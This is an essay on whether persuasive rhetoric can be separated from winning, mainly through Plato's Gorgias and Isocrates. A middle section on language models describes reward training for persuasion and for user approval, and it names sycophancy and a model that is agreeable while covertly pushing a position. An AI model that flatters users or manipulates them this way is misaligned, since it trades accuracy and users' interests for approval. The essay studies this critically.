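# Whether persuasive rhetoric can be separated from the goal of winning an audience over

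## What the question is and the terms it needs

Rhetoric is the skill of persuading people by speech or writing, and also the study of that skill. Greek teachers taught it for a fee in the second half of the fifth century BCE, and philosophers soon quarrelled with them over whether speakers can have the skill without the wish to win determining what they say. Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1925) is the classic statement of that quarrel. In it, Socrates asks Gorgias, a famous speaker visiting Athens from Sicily, what he teaches.

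In Plato's *Gorgias* (456b), Gorgias says he has often gone with his brother or other doctors to see patients who refused to take medicine or let the doctor cut or burn them. When the doctor failed to persuade a patient, Gorgias succeeded "by no other art than that of rhetoric."

If the story is true, what was good about the speech Gorgias made at the bedside? It may be that the speech worked, that it was true, or that it helped the patient. As Gorgias tells the story, all three seem to hold, so nobody has to choose. But he never repeats what he said, and it is easy to imagine versions in which only some of these answers hold. Perhaps he promised a frightened man that the hot iron would not hurt. Then the speech worked and helped the man, but it was false. Or perhaps he described the pain and the odds honestly, and the man sent everyone home. Or perhaps the doctor had the wrong disease in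 mind, and Gorgias talked the patient into an operation that killed him. In that version the speech worked as well as it did in the original, and Gorgias may have believed every word.

The last version is possible because Gorgias does not claim that rhetoric includes medicine. Earlier in Plato's dialogue, Socrates asks him whether rhetoric deals with the kind of discourse that teaches the sick how to get well, and he answers no. In the bedside story, his brother makes the medical judgment and Gorgias persuades the patient to consent. Gorgias then goes further, boasting that if an orator and a doctor competed before the Assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get the job if he wanted to. The orator would succeed by the same skill, but without a doctor to choose the treatment, and the city might end up with a physician who cannot treat anyone.

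### Why winning mattered in Athens

In Gorgias's day, Athenians settled many matters by voting after speeches. The Assembly, the regular meeting of male citizens, decided everything from treaties to the rules for ferry boats. *Athenian Democracy* (Blackwell, 2003) describes how a herald opened the debate by asking who wished to speak. Any male citizen in good standing could answer, whatever his trade or family. The citizens then voted, usually by raising their hands.

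The courts left even more to the speakers. Bers and Lanni (2003) explain in *An Introduction to the Athenian Legal System* that juries came from a pool of 6,000 male citizens over thirty. In the fourth century the smallest panel had 201 members, and some important cases went before 1,001, 1,501 or 2,001. No professional judge told the jurors what the law was or stopped a speaker who wandered off the point. Each litigant normally spoke for himself, sometimes from a script he had bought, while a water-clock measured his time. After the speeches, the jurors voted at once, without formal deliberation. Bers and Lanni add that the loser had no appeal against the verdict as such, and the penalty could be death. A litigant in these conditions had a strong reason to want a speech that would persuade the jury.

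Brown (2024), in *The Dangerous Game of Persuasion*, argues that a city that votes after hearing speeches gives power to the most persuasive speaker, and that Athenian decisions could reflect that person's will more than the people's. The Athenians knew of this danger, and Blackwell reports that the herald cursed anyone who would mislead the Assembly. Bers and Lanni note that jurors and bystanders could heckle a speaker who misdescribed the law.

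It is harder to say how far orators really beat experts. In another of Plato's dialogues, the *Protagoras*, which Blackwell cites, Socrates describes an Assembly that listens to builders about buildings and shipwrights about ships, and laughs down anyone else who tries to advise on them. But on the general government of the city, it will hear a shoemaker as readily as a rich man. Socrates says something similar to Gorgias just before the story of the patient. In Lamb's translation, available in the Perseus online library, Gorgias answers that Athens owed its walls and harbours to the advice of Themistocles and Pericles, who were politicians, not builders. Plato therefore gives evidence on both sides, and Gorgias's claim about the physician's job is best read as an attempt to promote the rhetoric he sells.

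Historians usually count Gorgias, who lived from about 485 to 380 BCE, among the sophists, professional teachers who travelled between Greek cities selling instruction in many subjects, above all public speaking and how to succeed in life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011), they belonged to no organisation and shared no doctrine, and the growth of democracy helped to create the demand for them. Kahn (1998), in *Sophists*, considers rhetoric the most important thing they taught. Most of their writings are lost, and much of what survives about them comes from Plato, who was keen to show that Socrates was not one of them. The Gorgias who tells the story of the patient is therefore a character written by an opponent, though Plato does not make him stupid.

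### Technique, aim and three questions

A technique here is a repeatable way of making a message persuasive, such as an example, an appeal to pity, or a choice of what to put first. An aim is what a speaker is trying to bring about. For a machine, it is the result its training pushes it towards. At the bedside, Gorgias's technique might have been a story about another patient who had also refused surgery, then changed his mind and recovered. His aim might have been the patient's consent, the patient's health, or a reputation for never failing. Because the same story would serve any of these aims, techniques and aims can seem easy to separate.

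Whether rhetoric can be separated from winning an audience over depends on what one is asking. The question of definition is whether one can say what rhetoric is without mentioning winning. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates suggests that rhetoric produces persuasion and has no other business, and Gorgias agrees. By that definition, Gorgias was practicing rhetoric when he talked a patient into treatment, because his speech produced consent, or at least because that was its aim. Socrates objects that the definition is too broad, since arithmetic teachers also persuade their pupils. Gorgias then limits rhetoric to persuasion about what is just and unjust in law courts and other public gatherings, which excludes his own example of the patient. A different kind of definition would describe what the speaker does: he works out what could be said to this particular patient and says it well. A speaker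 could do that even if the patient still refused.

The question of evaluation is whether we can call a technique good or bad apart from how it is used. Suppose Gorgias got a patient's consent to an operation by describing, slowly and in detail, how people die of the disease if it is left untreated. One observer thinks the description was as good as the operation it led to, so it was fine if the surgeon was right and terrible if he was a quack. Another thinks that terrifying a sick man until he stops thinking is a bad way to move him, even when the operation saves his life. The two observers can agree on every medical fact and on the outcome and still disagree about the technique.

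Another question is whether someone or something trained to win can stay answerable to another standard, such as truth. Suppose Gorgias sends twenty apprentices on the doctors' rounds, keeps those whose patients consent, dismisses the others, and never asks how the patients fared. After a year, the remaining apprentices might still care whether an operation is wise, or the method of selection might have favoured those who had stopped asking. No definition of rhetoric can settle this, so someone would have to observe the apprentices to find out.

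Someone can answer yes to one of these questions without having to answer yes to the others. Suppose a critic defines rhetoric as the skill of finding what might persuade this patient, whether or not he gives in. Her definition doesn't mention winning, so she answers yes to the question of definition. She can still predict that Gorgias's apprentices will become liars, because we can't infer from a skill's definition how a year of rewards and dismissals will affect the people who learn it. Her opponent defines rhetoric as winning people over, so he answers no to the question of definition. He can still condemn the terrifying description regardless of how anyone uses it. He can also believe that the apprentices would stay honest if the doctor sat in on their visits and dismissed anyone who misdescribed the operation. Both should therefore ask which separation is meant before answering whether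 rhetoric can be separated from winning.

### Language models and rewards

The question of training is hard to study in people because nobody can train large numbers of orators under controlled conditions and vary only what their teachers praise. Researchers can do something close to this with language models, which makes computer science relevant to a dispute about Greek oratory.

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and produces text that is likely to follow it. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. Engineers set these numbers by having the program repeatedly predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and by adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce its errors. The chatbots that many people now use are language models that have gone through further training. In one common kind of further training, the model writes an answer, some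 procedure gives the answer a score, called the reward, and software adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely. A model can be trained this way without wanting or enjoying anything. Whatever earns a high score becomes more common in its output, including things that its designers did not have in mind.

The outcome therefore depends on what the score measures. One way to reward a model for persuading listeners is to ask them for their opinion before and after a conversation, and score the model by how far they moved towards the position it had to defend. If the reward is for pleasing the user, people rate an answer or pick the better of two, and the score is their approval or a second model's prediction of it.

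These two rewards differ sharply in the case of Gorgias's patient, who has just said he does not need surgery. Telling him that he knows his own body best will please him but earn nothing for persuasion, because he still refuses. A blunt speech that leaves him resentful but willing earns the full reward for persuasion and probably a poor rating. Neither reward depends on whether he needs the operation, so if he does not, the flattering reply is safer only by luck.

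Researchers study both persuading and pleasing in language models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to make models more persuasive, and found significant gains even in small ones. The experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also included extra training for persuasion on political questions. The central term in research on pleasing is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. (In Athens a "sycophant" was a man who brought frivolous lawsuits, sometimes perhaps to extort money, and Bers and Lanni note that the modern English meaning is unrelated.) Rewarding approval does not necessarily reward sycophancy, since users may approve of being told the truth. But *Mind the Accuracy-Approval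 Gap* (2026) points out that although people widely value truthfulness in principle, the preferences they express as users can also reward agreement.

In practice, persuasion by argument and persuasion by agreeableness can mix. A listener may change his mind because the arguments were good, or because the speaker was so agreeable that the listener stopped resisting. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) treats these as separate routes to a change of opinion, and raises the possibility of a model that is accommodating in manner while it advances a position the user would otherwise reject. An experimenter cannot tell from a change of opinion alone which route the speaker took, and so has to measure agreeableness separately to find out.

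### Five positions

Gorgias holds that rhetoric is a neutral skill, like boxing, and that anyone who misuses it is to blame, not the teacher. Plato's Socrates answers that the aim of winning determines what the speaker says, so Gorgias is teaching a form of flattery. Aristotle, Plato's pupil, judges speakers by how well they find the means of persuasion that a case offers, and allows that a speaker can do this well and still lose. Others, including the Roman teacher Quintilian, make a good aim part of the art, so a person who persuades for wicked purposes does not count as a good orator. Many modern philosophers who write about manipulation ask whether a technique changes a listener's mind by giving him reasons he can recognise and weigh, or by bypassing his judgment.

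## Gorgias's case that rhetoric is a neutral skill

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Gorgias boasts that an orator could beat a doctor to the post of city physician. He then warns Socrates that people should use rhetoric as they would any other competitive skill, such as boxing, wrestling or fighting in armour (456c–457c). In *Plato on Power, Moral Responsibility and the Alleged Neutrality of Gorgias' Art*, Murray (2001) considers this speech probably the earliest surviving version of a defence that later teachers of rhetoric repeated, which blames students rather than teachers for its misuse.

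### The boxing argument

Gorgias compares rhetoric to combat training. A trained fighter can beat friend and enemy alike, but this gives him no right to hit his friends. If he goes home from wrestling school and hits his father and mother, Gorgias thinks nobody should hate or exile the trainer, who taught him to fight enemies and wrongdoers in self-defence. It is the son who is wicked for misusing the skill, rather than the trainer or the skill itself. Similarly, an orator's power to ruin the doctors' reputation gives him no reason to do it. If he uses that power unjustly, the city should hate, exile or execute him rather than his teacher.

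Barney, in *Gorgias' Defense* (2010), finds two arguments mixed together in this speech and thinks both fail. The first is that rhetoric is like boxing, and nobody blames boxing trainers, so nobody should blame teachers of rhetoric. The second is that teachers who pass on a skill intending it to be used justly are not to blame if students use it unjustly, and teachers of rhetoric teach theirs with that intention.

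Gorgias compares orators to boxers, but boxers rarely beat up their parents, which is plausibly why nobody blames their trainers. If orators misused their skill as rarely, Gorgias would not need to defend his profession, yet in the dialogue he defends it before anyone has accused him. He also says the skill is for self-defence, which presupposes that someone else is attacking.

Athenians had seen the accusation on stage. In Aristophanes' comedy *Clouds*, a young man learns clever speaking from the sophists, beats his father, and then argues that the beating was just. The father responds by burning down the school. Barney thinks Plato's boxer is meant to recall this scene. The lessons may not have made the son want to hit his father, but they helped him get away with it.

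The argument from purpose is no stronger, because Gorgias never mentions doing anything to make just use likely, not even telling his students to behave. It isn't enough that his lessons give nobody a new motive for wrongdoing, though perhaps he thinks it is. As Barney points out, Socrates and his host agree in Plato's *Republic* that it would be wrong to return borrowed weapons to a friend who has since gone mad. The weapons would give the friend no new motive either. Gorgias had also just advertised rhetoric by promising that it would make the doctor and the trainer your slaves and have the businessman making money for you. Barney compares his later warning to the rushed notice at the end of a car commercial telling viewers not to drive like that.

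Despite these objections, Gorgias is right that one student's misuse of a skill doesn't show that the skill is bad or that the teacher did wrong. A later teacher of rhetoric tried to build a better defence on this point.

### Isocrates and the inherited fortune

Isocrates, who ran a school of speaking in Athens, is traditionally said to have been a pupil of Gorgias. Late in life he wrote the *Antidosis* (translated by George Norlin, 1929), a defence of his career in the form of a courtroom speech, to answer the charge that he corrupted the young. He asks whether anyone would blame the ancestors of men who inherit large fortunes and use them to outrage their fellow citizens (251–253). He then imagines soldiers who turn their training on their own city, and boxers who skip the games and attack passers-by. In each case, he says, people would praise the instructors and put the offenders to death.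 He argues that we should treat the art of speaking in the same way, because we should not "form opposite judgements about similar things".

Isocrates then gives a reason for valuing speech. Other animals are faster and stronger than human beings, but people can persuade one another, and so they have founded cities, made laws and invented arts. He adds that we use the same arguments to persuade others in public as we do to think a matter over alone. If he is right, a city could hardly get rid of persuasion without getting rid of deliberation too.

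Isocrates's defence is stronger than Gorgias's because it relies on a wider principle, that a thing can be good even though some people do harm with it. He therefore doesn't need Gorgias's doubtful claim that teachers pass on their skill for just use. Barney calls such things presumptively good, meaning that they are by nature beneficial under normal conditions. Aristotle later made much the same reply, using strength, health and wealth as examples.

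Plato can answer Isocrates in two ways. Barney notes that in the *Meno* and the *Euthydemus* his Socrates calls only wisdom good in itself, since foolish people come to harm even through wealth and health. Few readers will want to go that far. The better answer is that Plato's charge is stronger than the one Isocrates addresses. Plato thinks rhetoric is a kind of flattery, so we should normally expect harm from it, not just when some orators go wrong. Pointing out that good things are sometimes abused doesn't answer that charge, though Isocrates's praise of speech as the founder of cities might be the start of an answer.

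### How Socrates refutes Gorgias

Socrates replies to the boxing argument by asking what an orator has to know, starting with Gorgias's boast about the doctor (Lamb's translation, on Perseus). Gorgias agrees that an orator is more convincing than a doctor only in front of a crowd, and that neither the crowd nor the orator knows medicine. So an ignorant speaker convinces an ignorant audience better than an expert does. Gorgias calls it a great convenience to be a match for the professionals after learning only this one art.

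Socrates then asks whether the orator is equally ignorant about right and wrong. Must a student know what is just before he comes to Gorgias, or will Gorgias only teach him to look as if he knew? Gorgias replies that if the student happens not to know these things, "he will learn them too from me." Socrates tells him to stop there, and argues as follows (460a–461b):

1. Every orator knows what is just, either from before or from Gorgias.
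2. Someone who has learned building is a builder, and someone who has learned music is a musician. In the same way, someone who has learned what is just is just.
3. A just person does what is just, and never wishes to act unjustly.
4. So an orator never wishes to act unjustly.

But the boxing argument defended the teacher of an orator who acts unjustly. If Gorgias accepts all three premises, no such orator can exist.

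Premise 1 may not accurately describe what Gorgias taught. He begins his answer with "I suppose", and in the *Meno* one of his students reports that he made no such claim. It is also unclear whether he could have taught justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Rhetoric and Poetry* (2003) describes him as unable to give an account of the moral qualities he says he teaches.

Premise 2 is much weaker. Arieti, in *The Gorgias*, objects that even an expert musician can play a wrong note, so it is far from obvious that someone who knows what justice is will never act unjustly. Also, we call people builders or musicians because they have an ability, and a builder who spends the rest of his life fishing is still a builder, but we call people just because of how they choose to act. A doctor who has learned which doses heal has usually learned which ones kill, and knowing this doesn't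 determine which he will give. The examples of building and music therefore show at most that someone who has learned justice is able to act justly. To show that he will, Socrates needs his own doctrine that people who know what is good will do it, which nobody has argued for here.

Premise 3 is easier to accept. If being just depends on what a person wishes to do, then a just person doesn't wish to act unjustly. But that makes it even harder to become just by taking a course.

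### Refuted, or only ashamed?

Polus, a student of Gorgias, is the first to complain. He interrupts to say that his teacher was ashamed to deny that an orator knows what is just and can teach it. Polus thinks that no one would deny this about himself and that it is bad taste to ask. Callicles, who takes over the argument later, agrees with him.

Scholars have divided along similar lines, as Barney explains. Dodds and Kahn side with Polus and treat premise 1 as an insincere concession, with Kahn stressing the social pressure on a famous teacher to claim that he trains only good men. On this view, Socrates has exposed an awkwardness in Gorgias's public position but proved nothing about rhetoric. Cooper objects that Socrates has given Gorgias no reason to accept premise 2.

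Barney and Irwin think Gorgias had good reasons of his own to agree that he teaches justice. He has said that he passes on his skill for just use, but this excuses him only if he can expect his students to be just, as he could if his lessons made them so. Irwin compares him with a dealer who sells guns to buyers he knows mean to commit murder, and who is to blame even if he hopes they won't. Barney thinks Gorgias never chose between two pictures of the orator, as an expert on justice who serves the community and as someone who gets people to work for his benefit and against their own.

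The two readings are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Gorgias may well have been ashamed to say that he teaches people to win and takes no interest in what they win, but he had a reason to be, since saying it would have ruined his excuse. If he takes premise 1 back, as Polus wants, the refutation fails because Socrates can no longer show that orators are just. Rhetoric is then once again a skill that good and bad people can both use, and Gorgias is a man who sells a dangerous skill to anyone who pays. So Socrates has damaged the defence of the teacher, but he has not yet shown that the skill itself isn't neutral.

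### Speech as a drug

It is unclear whether the real Gorgias ever compared rhetoric to boxing. Murray reports that Dodds thought the argument probably represents Gorgias's view, while Havelock warned that Plato lets him say very little. Two of Gorgias's own speeches survive and are better evidence of what he thought. In them he makes a rather different comparison.

Gorgias's *Encomium of Helen* defends Helen, whom the Greeks blamed for the Trojan War because she left her husband for Paris. Gorgias argues that if Paris took her by force, he did wrong and she was unfortunate. The same is true if he persuaded her, because speech is "a powerful lord" that can stop fear, remove pain, produce joy and increase pity. Gorgias later compares the effect of speech on the soul to the effect of drugs on the body. Some drugs end a disease and others end a life. Likewise, some speeches delight or frighten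 their hearers or give them courage, and others drug the soul with an evil persuasion. Łapiński (2025), in *Dusza, ciało i potęga słowa w Pochwale Heleny Gorgiasza*, a Polish study of the speech, argues that Gorgias can explain this power because he treats soul and body as a unity.

The drug comparison resembles the boxer comparison because the Greek word *pharmakon* covers both medicines and poisons, and whether a drug does good depends on who gives it to whom. But the person on the receiving end is in a different position. A boxer's opponent knows he is in a fight and can defend himself, and in the games he has agreed to be there. Someone whose wine has been drugged doesn't know that anything is being done to him. Gorgias needs that difference because he is trying to excuse Helen. If she had been like a losing boxer, people could fairly ask why she hadn't defended herself better.

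Courtroom speeches resemble boxing in that everyone in an Athenian court knew both litigants were trying to win. But a litigant's speech is supposed to work on the jurors, not on the other litigant, who is his opponent. The nearest thing to a juror at a boxing match is the official who decides the result, and drugging that official is not boxing. The sick man who refused the knife was even less like an opponent, because nobody told him there was a contest and Gorgias was there as his doctor's brother.

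The *Defence of Palamedes* gives reason to doubt the *Encomium*, because in it Gorgias worries that speech is too weak rather than too powerful. Odysseus falsely accuses Palamedes, a Greek hero, of betraying the army to Troy. Palamedes argues with great care that he neither could have committed the crime nor would have wanted to, yet he fears that speeches cannot make the truth about what happened pure and clear to listeners. In the legend, the Greeks condemn him, although an innocent man who spoke this well would have had little to fear if speech worked as reliably as a drug.

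Gorgias wrote both works as display pieces for invented occasions, so neither is reliable evidence of what he believed. They do show that the boxing comparison depends on how much power speech has. Listeners are a little like opponents in a ring if they can notice what a speaker is doing and resist it. But if he can move them without their noticing, the drug is the better comparison, and someone who teaches people to use drugs on others should explain when that is allowed.

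### Any conclusion, or any means?

Rhetoric can be called neutral in two senses. It may be neutral about conclusions, meaning that a trained speaker can argue either side of any question. Or it may be neutral about means, meaning that no technique is objectionable in itself and whether its use is objectionable depends on the cause it serves. Gorgias moves from one sense to the other without saying so, but his boxing argument supports only the first.

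An orator can use the same example from history to argue for war on Monday and for peace on Tuesday, just as a boxer can use the same left hook on an honest man or a thief. This neutrality about conclusions seems unobjectionable, since a city that debates a war needs speakers on each side. But boxing is not neutral about means, because some blows are fouls no matter who the opponent is. A trainer who taught his pupils to hide a stone in the fist could not excuse himself by saying that he meant them to use it only on bad people.

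Gorgias might answer that he was talking about self-defence, and that the rules of a boxing match don't apply when a robber attacks. That may excuse deceiving the robber, but orators mostly address patients, jurors and fellow citizens, who have not attacked anybody.

Gorgias also calls unjust use "incorrect", which can mean either that a skill was used for a bad end or that it was used badly. Barney compares two ways of using a car incorrectly. Someone who drives the getaway car in a bank robbery acts wrongly, but he may drive superbly. Someone who steers into a river has driven badly. Gorgias's wicked student is like the getaway driver, because he goes wrong only in his choice of cause. So Gorgias's account doesn't allow for the criticism that a speaker used a bad technique in a good cause, which is what a critic of the frightening speech at the bedside would want to say.

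### Measuring persuasive language

A modern version of Gorgias's view is that persuasiveness is a dual-use capability, one that can serve both helpful and harmful purposes. If so, it should be possible to measure how persuasive a piece of writing is without considering its purpose. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) tried to do this in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, with language models that newer ones have since replaced. They defined persuasive language as a style of writing that aims to influence the reader through rhetorical strategies and devices. Their definition covers both propaganda and charity appeals, whether or not they persuade anyone.

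The researchers took short English texts from clickbait, online debates, conversations about giving to charity, American presidential debates, and news articles containing propaganda. Three language models rewrote the texts to sound more or less persuasive, keeping them about the same length. For each of 2,697 pairs, three people with degrees in the arts or humanities chose the version with more persuasive language and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. The researchers turned these answers into a score from −3 to 3 and trained another model to predict it, so that they could rate new systems without hiring new readers.

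The readers agreed fairly well, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They also recognised toned-down versions more reliably than versions that a model had tried to make more persuasive. In another test, the researchers gave one model different personas, or instructions about what sort of character to write as. The amount of persuasive language changed substantially, even when they asked the model only to paraphrase, without mentioning persuasion.

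This partly supports Gorgias on the question of definition. People can recognise persuasive writing, and roughly agree on how much of it there is, without knowing whether it won anyone over. But persuasive language is still defined as language intended to influence the reader. Pauli and colleagues have therefore separated persuasion from success, and from good and bad purposes, but not from the attempt to persuade. They also measured how persuasive a text seems to people comparing styles, which may differ from how many minds it would change.

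Their scale is also neutral about means. Some of the source texts came from collections in which earlier researchers had marked fallacies and propaganda techniques, but the new scores rate every device on the same scale. A charity appeal might earn a 2 for a vivid and accurate description of a hungry child, and a news story might get the same score for a false alarm about foreigners. Someone would have to read the texts to tell the two cases apart.

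## Plato's case that the aim of winning shapes the speech

Socrates has a stronger objection to rhetoric than the one that led Gorgias to contradict himself about justice. He argues that a speaker who wants what Gorgias counts as success will let the audience's reactions decide what he says. This objection doesn't depend on whether orators are good people or whether their teachers are to blame.

### The argument

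Plato never sets the argument out in one place. Gorgias grants part of it early on, Callicles accepts another part much later, and in between Socrates explains to Polus why he doesn't admire rhetoric. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The whole business of rhetoric is to produce persuasion in an audience (453a).
2. People who practise a skill choose their materials and methods by what counts as success in it (503d–e).
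3. Before an audience of non-experts, a speaker who seems to know does better than one who knows (459b–c), and one who offers what is pleasant does better than one who offers what is beneficial (464d–e).
4. So an orator before such an audience chooses what to say, in what order and in what tone, by how the audience will react.
5. So to call a speech good as rhetoric is only to say that it wins.

Premise 2 comes from Socrates' remark that painters, builders and shipwrights select their materials and fit them together to give the work a certain form, rather than picking them up at random. He is describing a good orator when he says this, but the principle applies equally to a bad one.

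Suppose the doctor and the orator in Gorgias's boast are competing to be city physician. The doctor tells the Assembly that he loses one fever patient in five, because he thinks it ought to know. The orator expects that mentioning dead patients would lose him votes, so he leaves them out, starts with his most famous recovery, and sounds certain throughout. If he thought this crowd admired candour, he would admit to some deaths to win its votes. Socrates therefore needs to claim only that an orator includes a truth when it helps him and omits it when it doesn't, not that orators always lie.

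Premises 1 and 2 would lead to something like step 4 with any audience, since a speaker who wants to persuade a panel of doctors also chooses what will persuade them. But doctors are hard to persuade of bad medicine, and premise 3 explains why the choice matters more in front of a crowd, where the speech that wins can be very different from the true one.

Step 5 adds little to premise 1. If persuasion is the whole business of rhetoric, a speech can be good only at persuading. (It would be fairer to write "is likely to win", since even the best speech can fail to persuade a juror with a grudge.) So the conclusion depends heavily on Gorgias's early concession that rhetoric has no other business.

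Gorgias also concedes that believing something differs from having learned it, because only belief can be false, although in both cases someone has been persuaded. He agrees that orators in court produce only belief about right and wrong. Socrates suggests this is because nobody could teach so many people about such important matters in a short time (454c–455a). This would hold even for an orator who knew all about justice and wanted to share that knowledge.

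### Craft, knack and flattery

When Polus asks what sort of art rhetoric is, Socrates says it isn't one. He calls it a knack for producing gratification and pleasure, like cookery (462b–e). This contradicts Polus, who claimed in a treatise to have made rhetoric an art.

A craft (Greek *technē*) aims at a real good, and its practitioners can explain why their methods work. A knack (*empeiria*) is a routine that people learn from experience and can't explain. Plato has Socrates illustrate the difference with medicine and cookery (501a). A doctor has studied the nature of the patient and the causes of what he does, while a cook remembers what usually happens. The cook may know that guests ask for more when he adds honey, but he has never investigated what pleasure is or what causes it.

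Socrates also calls rhetoric a branch of flattery, *kolakeia*. A flatterer in this sense gives people pleasure without caring whether it makes them better or worse, and he passes this off as looking after them. A cook who claims to know which foods are best for the body is posing as a doctor. Socrates finds the same relation in four places:

| What needs care | Craft | Flattering imitation |
|---|---|---|
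| The body, through exercise | Gymnastic | Self-adornment |
| The body, through treatment | Medicine | Cookery |
| The soul, through laws | Legislation | Sophistry |
| The soul, through the courts | Justice | Rhetoric |

Socrates states the result as a proportion, as a geometer would: "as cookery is to medicine, so is rhetoric to justice" (Gorgias 465c). A properly working court does for the soul what a doctor does for the body. The orator offers the court something that looks like justice but is more pleasant to vote for.

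The comparison also explains how flatterers avoid detection. Many people look healthy when only a doctor or trainer could see that they aren't. Socrates adds that the soul supervises the body, and that if the body judged food by its own enjoyment, nobody could tell cookery from medicine (465c–d). A diner can at least know that too much honey cake is bad for him even while he enjoys the taste. A juror is worse off, though Socrates doesn't say so, because he has to judge the flattery with the same mind that is enjoying it.

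However, Gorgias agreed that rhetoric produces persuasion, while Socrates tells Polus that it produces pleasure, and a speech can persuade without pleasing. Gorgias had just described persuading a sick man to let a surgeon cut or burn him, which is unlike the pleasure a cook offers. Socrates could reply that the speech was pleasant even though the surgery wasn't, but Gorgias may equally have frightened the man into it. Orators also win votes with fear and anger, so "flattery" is too narrow a name for what they do. Step 4 doesn't depend on the name, because an orator can choose a frightening speech, like a pleasant one, by how the audience reacts.

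### The doctor, the cook and the children

Socrates first imagines a cook and a doctor competing before boys, or men as foolish as boys, over who understands good and bad food. He says the doctor would starve to death (464d–e). Near the end of the dialogue he turns the contest into a trial (521e–522a). Callicles has warned him that some worthless accuser might drag him into court. Socrates agrees, and says he would be like a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children.

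In Plato's version of the prosecution speech, the cook tells the jury of children that the doctor has done them all a great deal of harm. He says the doctor cuts and burns them, starves them, and makes them drink bitter medicine, whereas the cook has always stuffed them with nice things. If the doctor truthfully replied that he did it all for their health, the jury would howl.

Much of the cook's speech is true, since the doctor did cut the children and the medicine was bitter. The cook misleads them by calling this harm and leaving out its purpose, so a rule against stating false facts would barely restrict him. The doctor replies with the one fact that should decide the case, what the treatment caused later, but the children are judging it by how it felt.

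As Socrates tells it, the doctor would lose if he spoke as a doctor. He could win by promising the jury honey cakes, or by making up a story about what the cook puts in the soup, but then he would be choosing his words just as the cook does.

A better speaker could ask a boy who had a fever last winter how he felt before the medicine and how he felt a week after it. That would be honest and relevant, and much more persuasive than announcing that it was all for the children's health. Socrates gets Callicles to agree that the doctor would be at a loss for words, but doctors don't have to be bad at explaining things. The story gives good reason to think that honest speakers start at a disadvantage before bad judges, but much less reason to think that they must lose.

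Socrates expects the same treatment. His accusers will say that he corrupts the young by confusing them, and he will be unable to point to any pleasures he has provided. Plato wrote this prediction after an Athenian jury had sentenced the real Socrates to death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was condemned partly because people suspected him of being a sophist, someone who twisted words and taught others to do it. If so, Socrates, who compares himself to the doctor, was condemned partly on suspicion of being the kind of speaker he compares to the cook.

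### Becoming like the audience

The argument so far is only about speeches, so an orator could still flatter the Assembly in public and think clearly about politics in private. Socrates thinks this is unlikely, and he explains why by describing life under a tyrant (510a–511a).

Suppose a ruler is savage and uneducated, and a young man wants power and safety. He needs the ruler's friendship, and friends resemble each other. The ruler will fear anyone much better than himself and despise anyone much worse. So the young man must train himself, from as early as possible, to enjoy and dislike the same things as the ruler. He will end up powerful and well protected, but also unjust, because he has made himself resemble an unjust man.

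Socrates then puts the Athenian people in the tyrant's place (513a–c). If Callicles wants great power in the city, he must be "no mere imitator" of the people and become as much like them as he can. Whoever makes him most like them will make him the politician and orator he wants to be, because everyone enjoys words that suit his own character and dislikes words that suit someone else's.

Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates teases Callicles for being in love with two Demoses, the Athenian people (*dēmos* in Greek) and a handsome youth of that name. Socrates says Callicles can't contradict either of them. When the Assembly disagrees with something Callicles is saying, he changes his position and says what it wants to hear.

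Socrates doesn't explain why a good imitation wouldn't be enough, given that a tyrant can only choose his friends by what he sees of them. Perhaps a man who speaks before the same crowd for years will give himself away if he doesn't share its tastes. Or perhaps the performance changes him, so that after twenty years of finding out what the Assembly likes and saying it with feeling, he no longer has opinions of his own. Both explanations are plausible, but they are psychological claims, and testing them would require observing many speakers.

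Athenian history causes some trouble for Socrates here. When Callicles names Themistocles, Cimon, Miltiades and Pericles as good leaders, Socrates answers that the Athenians turned on all four. They convicted Pericles of embezzlement, banished Cimon and Themistocles, and nearly threw Miltiades into a pit. Socrates concludes that the four leaders used neither the genuine art of rhetoric nor the flattering kind (515d–517a). But they had led the city before it turned on them. If they did so without flattery, a politician can have great power among the people without becoming like them. If they did flatter, flattery was a less reliable way to keep power than Callicles might hope.

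Socrates says that he too has two loves, Alcibiades and philosophy. In another translation, *Gorgias (Excerpts)*, he calls his own words an echo of philosophy, who always tells him the same thing and isn't capricious. So he and Callicles both repeat what their loves say, but Socrates thinks he is better off because the Assembly, which Callicles loves, keeps changing its mind.

### Wanting to be refuted

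Before he refutes Gorgias, Socrates stops to ask whether he should go on (457c–458b). He has noticed that people in a dispute often get annoyed when told they are wrong. They assume the other person is jealous, they argue to beat him rather than to find anything out, and sometimes they trade insults until the bystanders wish they hadn't come. Socrates says he would be as glad to be refuted as to refute someone else. He thinks being refuted is the greater benefit, because it is better to lose a false belief of one's own than to rid someone else of one.

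A speaker's aim changes what he says. A man urging the Assembly to build a harbour may know that silt might fill it within ten years. If he wants to win, he will mention the silt only if a rival is likely to bring it up and he has a good answer ready. If he wants to know whether Athens should build the harbour, he will mention the silt at once, ask whether anyone can answer the objection and, unlike the man who wants to win, be pleased to hear that nobody can.

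Premise 2 is as true of Socrates as of Gorgias, since an inquirer also chooses what to say according to his aim. Socrates recommends a different aim, one that a person can achieve even if he loses the argument.

Anyone can claim to have this aim, though. Gorgias immediately says that he does, but then worries that some of the listeners may have other things to do. The audience cheers for the discussion to continue, and Callicles, whom Socrates has not yet questioned, says he has hardly ever enjoyed one so much.

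How far a speaker lets others challenge and correct him is better evidence of the wish. Socrates asks for short answers, so that each step is open to challenge. He offers to let Polus take back anything that Gorgias conceded by mistake (461d–462a), and later he asks the company to stop him if he grants himself anything false (506a). A litigant timed by a water-clock and facing a possible death sentence could hardly risk such offers.

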